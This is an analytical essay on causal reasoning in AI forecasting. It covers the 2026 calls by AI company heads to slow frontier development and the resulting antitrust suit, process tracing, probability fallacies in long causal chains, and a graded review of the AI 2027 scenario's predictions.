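OpenAI's records of how its researchers use agents are informative about the other two explanations. In January 2026, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. An AI that could choose good research directions would be worth a great deal to OpenAI, and the company is trying to build one. If strategy and usefulness were enough, planning should have advanced along with coding.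 It may lag because it takes so long to find out whether a research direction was a good one. (Output is an imperfect measure, though, since a plan takes far fewer tokens to write than a program.)

It is better to estimate how long automated coding would have been delayed without each cause than to divide the credit into percentages that add up to 100. If automated coding needed both public code and a large training budget, removing either would have prevented it, so each could be given full credit. Estimating the delay for deliberate strategy would require the laboratories' internal budgets from about 2019 onwards, which they haven't published.

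### The slowdown calls of September 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signers included senior scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied the same day that they agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that this exchange was an illegal agreement and that it reduces the value of what they pay for (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

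Companies share an aim if they want the same result. They coordinate if each acts because the others have agreed to act too. The executives' writing clearly shows a shared aim, but it shows coordination much less clearly.

The only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) remarks that this lets others check what Anthropic does, but isn't slowing down. A second step included limits on the pace of progress, but Amodei said companies would need government support for it. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports that Altman responded by agreeing about pacing and promising to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step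 Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. None of these statements set a date or a limit on compute.

The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself or ask Congress for rules. They object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. Their argument is worth taking seriously, because a public offer and a public acceptance could amount to an agreement without any secret meeting. But in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that parallel conduct is not enough to support such a claim, since competitors often do the same thing for their own reasons.

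The companies' later behaviour looks more like separate decisions. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei revealed at the end of November that Anthropic had put off training its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in the summer, but that was before Amodei's essay and followed a security incident involving its own agents.

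Google's releases are weak evidence against an agreement, because Google may have trained those models before September, and companies sometimes break agreements. The companies' training schedules and their messages to each other from before and after 12 September would be more useful. If a company had made its delay conditional on a rival's, that would point strongly to coordination. If the lawsuit gets far enough, the court could order the companies to hand over these records.

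Some critics see a different plan behind the calls. TheWrap mentions the charge that regulation would protect Anthropic's lead from smaller competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, presented the proposal as a response to Chinese competition. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow down leading companies like itself.

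A company that would benefit from a rule may support it for other reasons. If Anthropic wanted only to hold back competitors, we would expect it to campaign for rules without slowing down before they applied to everyone. The six-week delay is therefore some evidence against that explanation, unless Anthropic had an undisclosed technical or commercial reason for it.

### Ideology and competition

Other explanations focus on what shapes people's plans. Gebru and Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that a family of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They trace these ideologies to the Anglo-American eugenics movement and say that the movement to build AGI uses the language of safety to avoid accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks instead. The organisation Globaia's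 summary of the paper adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

Accounts based on competition don't assume that the actors share beliefs. In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes processes that lead to the same outcome whoever carries them out. In the essay's main story, companies automate more and more of their management and production, and those that hold back lose business to those that don't. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces both, economies and governments have less reason to serve people, so humans can lose influence without any AI seizing power.

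One dispute fits Critch's account closely. The US government asked Anthropic to remove safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, the government cancelled its contract, and OpenAI took the contract over, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*. Anthropic's principles changed which company did the work, but not whether the government had a supplier. (That doesn't show that the government got the same terms.)

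The ideological account is better at explaining the beginning. DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build general intelligence in 2010 and 2015, when hardly anyone would have paid for it, so market pressure can't have been the main reason, but the founders' beliefs plausibly were. Competition better explains why so many companies with different founders later joined in. The claim about eugenics is harder to use in a forecast, because where an idea came from doesn't show how it affects a decision about chips or safety tests today.

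Records could help show whether ideology or competition has more influence on a laboratory. New leaders with different beliefs should change its direction if ideology is stronger, but should soon make much the same choices as their predecessors if competition is. The two can also strengthen each other. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic races towards superintelligence because it believes a responsible company should lead, and that this induces others to race.

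### When "nobody planned it" becomes "nobody can change it"

People who reject the idea of a master plan can make the opposite error of treating the system as inevitable and its decision-makers as powerless. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In the same essay, he called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. Eight months later, although competition had not eased, he argued that companies must slow down and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He still considers a complete pause infeasible, but that is a much narrower claim than saying AI can't be substantially slowed.

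"Someone will build it" also leaves open when, and with what safeguards. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months (13 weeks), the delay used up about 46% of it. Anthropic slowed down alone despite the intense pressure not to, which the July statement correctly described.

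Anthropic has also restricted the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. It now bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If a new model takes about three months to train, 14 days adds at most about 15% to each cycle, and 90 days could nearly double it. The slowdown would be smaller than that, because people and older models would keep working.

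Believing that an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. A laboratory that is sure its rivals will go ahead has less reason to hold back, and its rivals then see it going ahead. Suppose five laboratories decide independently whether to wait before a dangerous step, and each has a 60% chance of waiting. The chance that all five wait is only 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%, so the step looks almost inevitable. But if a law requiring all five to wait had a 60% chance of passing, and they obeyed it, the chance that all five wait would be at least 60%.

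## Testing a chain against evidence and rival explanations

A causal chain can fit everything that has happened so far and still be wrong, because another chain may fit it too. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cut its serving costs by 20%, and the next day it lowered the price of its small model Luna by 80%. An analyst who suspects that the saving caused the price cut can check the link with four questions.

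1. Did the cause come first? The order of the announcements doesn't settle this. If OpenAI chose the new price in May and Sol rewrote the kernels in June, the link fails.
2. Did the intermediate step happen? The saving had to lower the cost of serving Luna in particular, which OpenAI's accounts would show.
3. Would the effect have happened anyway? The prices of similar models at companies without the saving are a guide. If those prices fell by 60% over the same months, to 0.4 of their old level, while Luna's fell to 0.2, only the last halving needs a special explanation.
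4. What else predicts the same record? A saving on every model predicts similar price cuts on every model. Pressure from cheap rivals predicts the deepest cuts where those rivals are strongest. OpenAI cut Luna far more than Terra and left Sol's price alone, which looks more like competition.

The third question can mislead. Suppose the saving prompted the cut, but competition would have forced the same cut a week later. Luna would have become cheap either way, yet the saving still caused the cut. Philosophers call this *preemption*, because one cause acts before its backup can. An explanation of the July cut should therefore mention the saving, even though removing such savings would change a price forecast little.

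### Process tracing

*Process tracing* tests a causal claim by looking for evidence of each step within a single case. Political scientists use it for events such as wars, which are often too few and too different for statistics. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera sorts these tests by how much they can prove.

A *hoop test* checks for evidence that should exist if the claim is true, such as a suspect's presence in town on the day of the crime. A suspect who was abroad is almost certainly innocent, but many innocent people were also in town. A *smoking-gun test* checks for evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false, such as the suspect holding the weapon. Few guilty people are caught that way, so the absence of such evidence does little to clear a suspect.

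The table shows the effect on a claim that starts with a probability of 50%. The chances of finding the evidence are made up.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | If it is false | Probability of the claim if the evidence turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The claim that AI's help with research caused most of this acceleration is a good one to test.

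The obvious test the claim must pass is timing. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research, so the evidence fits the claim poorly at the start of the acceleration. It fits better in mid-2026, when Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2024.

The extra code also had to lead to more experiments, and the experiments to better models. Staff told METR that they now test far more ideas, which supports the first link. It is harder to tell from outside whether the experiments led to better models.

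Rival explanations must pass hoop tests too. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Epoch AI found strong evidence in April 2026 that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's baseline already includes eight months of the effect of reasoning models. That explanation therefore has to account for a second acceleration after October. Hiring would have to be very large to explain the change. Greenblatt's rule implies that, with the same compute, doubling research output would take about 3.5 times as many researchers as the old trend would have supplied.

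An experiment could supply smoking-gun evidence. Anthropic could list the improvements in its newest model, identify those that depended on AI's help, train smaller versions of the model with and without them, and measure how much of the gain disappears. METR saw records that might be nearly as useful. Its list of data, which thezvi quotes, includes information attributing progress to specific staff and internal documents on research that AI did autonomously.

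Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can't tell whether those records contained conclusive evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR's own Ajeya Cotra wants far more concrete evidence. The missing details leave the claim uncertain but are hardly a reason to disbelieve it, since Anthropic would probably have redacted them whether or not they supported it. On the public evidence, AI's help best explains the later part of the acceleration but explains its beginning poorly.

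### Why causation can fail to carry through a chain

Even if every link in a chain is true, the first event may not have made the last one more likely. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock discusses a standard example in a 2001 paper on the intransitivity of causation. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but we wouldn't say the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Ned Hall examines similar cases in *Causation and the Price of Transitivity* (2000).

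The boulder affects the hiker's survival in two ways. It prompts the hiker to duck, which helps, but it also creates the danger that makes ducking necessary. Someone who traces only the first effect would wrongly conclude that the boulder makes the hiker more likely to survive.

US export controls on chips may have pushed Chinese researchers to improve their algorithms and still left them with worse models. Suppose the controls cut a Chinese laboratory's compute from 100 units to 40, and the shortage drives its researchers to double the efficiency of their algorithms. The laboratory now has the equivalent of 80 units. The controls caused the efficiency work, and the efficiency work caused a better model, because without it the laboratory would have had only 40 units. But without the controls it would have had 100, so the claim "Export controls helped China build better models" is false here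 even though both links are true. If the shortage had tripled efficiency, the laboratory would have had the equivalent of 120 units and the claim would have been true.

If the first event affects the last only through the events between them, and each event either happens or doesn't, the effects of the links multiply. Suppose A raises the chance of B from 20% to 70%, and B raises the chance of C from 30% to 60%. A then raises the chance of C from 36% to 51%. That is an increase of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points, which is smaller than the effect of either link.

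A chain can also break because its middle term covers two different things. At many laboratories, more code used to mean more experiments, and AI now produces more code. But if the extra code goes into dashboards that nobody would have built before, it isn't the kind that led to experiments.

### How likely is a long story?

If a forecast depends on six links, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, its probability is 0.8⁶ ≈ 26%. Most people would estimate a much higher probability, because each step makes the next easier to imagine.

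In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people can judge a chain of events more likely than one of the events in it, an error they called the *conjunction fallacy*. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that a suspension of relations would follow. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The longer story can't be more likely, because it includes the suspension.

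The wording of a question affects how often people make the mistake. In another of their experiments, 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, the share fell to 25%. An analyst can use the same method by imagining 100 versions of 2027 and counting those in which, for example, both an export ban cuts the supply of chips and AI revenue stalls.

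Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, warns against the opposite error, which he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*: splitting an outcome into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to get a tiny number. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%, and rounded the result to 2%. Trump won the nomination. That one result can't prove that 2% was too low, but Silver later acknowledged that he hadn't used a statistical model to produce the estimate.

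Yudkowsky gives several reasons why multiplying the probabilities of a chain's stages can produce too low a result. One is that people are reluctant to assign a stage 95% or 99% even when that is justified. Six stages at 95% each have a joint probability of 74%.

People who multiply the separate probabilities of a chain's links forget to update the later ones on the earlier ones having held. Suppose each of six links is 99% likely to hold if investors stay keen and 61% likely if they don't, and the two cases are equally likely. Each link on its own then has a probability of 80%, and multiplying the six gives 26%. But the links all depend on investors, so the chance that all six hold is (0.99⁶ + 0.61⁶)/2 ≈ 50%. Once five links have held, there is about a 92% chance that investors are keen, and the sixth link is about 96% likely to hold.

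Finally, the outcome may not need those particular stages. If three independent routes lead to the same result and each has a 26% chance, the chance of the result is 1 − 0.74³ ≈ 59%. People underestimate the routes they haven't listed. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, the share people gave to "all other problems" rose from about 8% to only 14%, when it should have risen to 47%.

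Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a causal chain estimates the probability of that particular chain, but the probability of an outcome must include every route to it. The chance that AI automates its own research in 2027 through coding agents, as one scenario describes, is lower than the chance that it does so in 2027 by any means. An analyst who gives the first figure as the chance of automation by any means will underestimate it.

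### Does breaking a forecast into parts help?

In experiments, whether splitting an estimate into factors and multiplying them improves accuracy has depended on the quantity being estimated. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?*, reanalysed 15 estimation problems from earlier studies. Splitting improved accuracy on the nine with very large and uncertain answers but gave no advantage on the other six. In new experiments with 280 people, it again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities and often made other estimates worse.

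These were mostly questions about facts that somebody could look up, so they are only a rough guide to forecasting. Still, they suggest splitting a quantity into parts when it is as uncertain as the world's AI compute in 2029, for which plausible estimates could differ 100-fold. An AI company's revenue next quarter is probably better estimated directly, because its recent trend already predicts it well and separate estimates of customers, tokens and prices could each introduce an error.

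One badly estimated factor can also ruin a forecast whose other factors are accurate. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast transformative AI from three main trends: willingness to spend, compute per dollar and algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander's retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten finds that the forecast was close on spending and the price of compute, but that it had algorithms improving by about 30% a year when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, that is 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7-fold improvement instead of 3⁵ = 243-fold, an error of about 65 times. The factors are multiplied together, as elasticities are, so accuracy in the others could not offset this error.

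Alexander traces the mistake to a paper that measured the fall in compute needed to match AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, at recognising images. Matching AlexNet was easy by then, so there was little room left for improvement. Without the breakdown, people would have known only that the forecast was too slow, not why.

### Hindsight

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think they could have predicted it. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) gave readers a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Readers who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who were told that the British had won, and had to answer as if they didn't know, gave it 57%. The effect was similar for groups that Fischhoff told a false outcome.

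AI forecasting gives people many chances to claim in hindsight that something was obvious. In November 2025, after the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said his AI timelines had lengthened, Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the problems with Kokotajlo's best-known scenario should have been clear from the start. A year later, METR's report led Kokotajlo to shorten his timelines again, and thezvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have made many of these updates months earlier. Neither was simply relying on hindsight, since Marcus had criticized the scenario when it came out and thezvi had also been expecting fast progress, but they can't both be right about what was obvious.

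The remedy is to write forecasts down with dates and probabilities, as the authors of that scenario did.

### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent. In its causal chain, AI agents become good at coding, AI companies use them to speed up research, and that research produces better agents. In the scenario, AI automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

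When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Its authors therefore expected reality to run somewhat slower than the scenario.

By December 2026, the record looked like this:

| Prediction | What happened | Timing | Bearing on the mechanism |
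|---|---|---|---|
| In 2025, agents change coding but struggle as personal assistants | Both happened | On time | Supports the link from agents to coding |
| 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% by then, and 81% by the end of the year | At least six months late | Weak, since the test covers only part of coding |
| Leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly early | Supports the link from capability to revenue |
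| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October | About four months late | Investors responded, but more slowly |
| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0–2 months | Not a question of timing | Wrong about how closely rivals would follow |
| AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by about spring 2027 | METR's figures imply this for Anthropic in autumn 2026 | About five months early | Supports the link from AI to research, if AI was the cause |

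Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) independently supports the first row. OpenAI's trial of Instant Checkout with Walmart had disappointing results, while the head of Anthropic's coding product said in January that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. AI-written code is evidence for only the first link of the self-improving loop, though Observer takes it to mean that the loop is now visible.

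Most of the other outcomes come from Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they concluded in February that the quantities they could measure were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed, which a preliminary update in July raised to about 75%. They also recorded a probable miss on compute. Their best guess, though they were very unsure, was that no company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. If that is right, capability kept rising without one of the inputs the scenario relied on.

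The overall score depends on how the predictions are averaged. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* averages within each category first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. According to a footnote, counting every prediction equally would give a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors give compute less weight because they are more interested in what AI can do, which is a sensible reason, but a choice like this should be made before the results are in.

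The same footnotes describe how to turn the score into a new forecast. The scenario's takeoff starts about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65% of the scenario's speed, it would start after 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months and end after 33/0.65 ≈ 51 months, or in December 2027 and mid-2029. This assumes that progress stays at 65% of the scenario's speed, which is doubtful for a scenario about acceleration.

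A critic at the blog Second Thoughts argued that 65% was too generous. The most important part of the forecast was how much AI was speeding up its own development, and Lifland and Kokotajlo's spreadsheet put that at only 17% of the predicted pace. They replied that the figure was low mainly because they had changed their minds about the starting point.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the scenario had AI's speed-up rising from 1.2 to 1.5 over some period, and the revised estimate is that it rose from 1.05 to 1.25. The speed-up gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.3 (17%) if measured from the old starting point of 1.2, but 0.2 (67%) if measured from the revised one of 1.05. The critic accepted the point and corrected the post.

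Second Thoughts was right about which link matters most, and a wrong estimate of where AI stood in April 2025 is still an error. The authors also admit they can't observe the speed-up directly and have to make an educated guess. The more reliable numbers in the grading, such as test scores and revenue, mostly concern the links people dispute least.

Second Thoughts also argues that the view that AI progress will explode and the view that it will run into complications predict much the same events until AI becomes very capable, which bears on the fourth question in the checklist. Lifland disagreed that the two would look identical, and the critic softened the wording. But most of what happened in 2025 was compatible with both views, so predicting it correctly is only weak evidence for the scenario's account of 2027.

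It is fairer to compare a forecast with other forecasts than with perfection. Respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified for the end of 2025, at 88%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, whereas *AI 2027* was close on the leading company's revenue. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters and AI experts expected slower progress than occurred over the 18 months to October 2026, and that those who were too optimistic were mostly heads of AI companies.

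*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) later used METR's estimates for Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), five months ahead of the scenario. This calculation relies on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. With Tadepalli's 44%, the figure would be 1 + 0.44 × 0.9 ≈ 1.4. The estimate also covers only one company, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration in October.

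The group's newer and more elaborate model did worse than the scenario on this point. In August it had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive. A surprise this large should reduce confidence in a model. If the forecasters had been 90% sure of theirs, and the alternative gave the same result a 40% chance, their confidence should fall to (0.9 × 0.04)/(0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 47%. Lifland and colleagues started looking for what was wrong with the model but had reached no firm conclusion when they published.

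Everyone in the group now expects that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. thezvi puts the chance somewhat below 50%. The group is confident partly because METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that conclusion.

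Marcus's announcement that the *AI 2027* scenario had been postponed was premature, because its central dates haven't arrived, although he was right that events were very unlikely to follow it in every detail. The earlier links, from agents to coding and from coding to faster research, have held up reasonably well, at least at Anthropic. The link from faster research to AI that chooses its own research directions has barely been tested. It will have failed if coding is fully automated in 2027 but progress still depends on people for the important ideas. If AI takes over research, but not until 2029, the scenario's date will have been wrong even though its mechanism was right.
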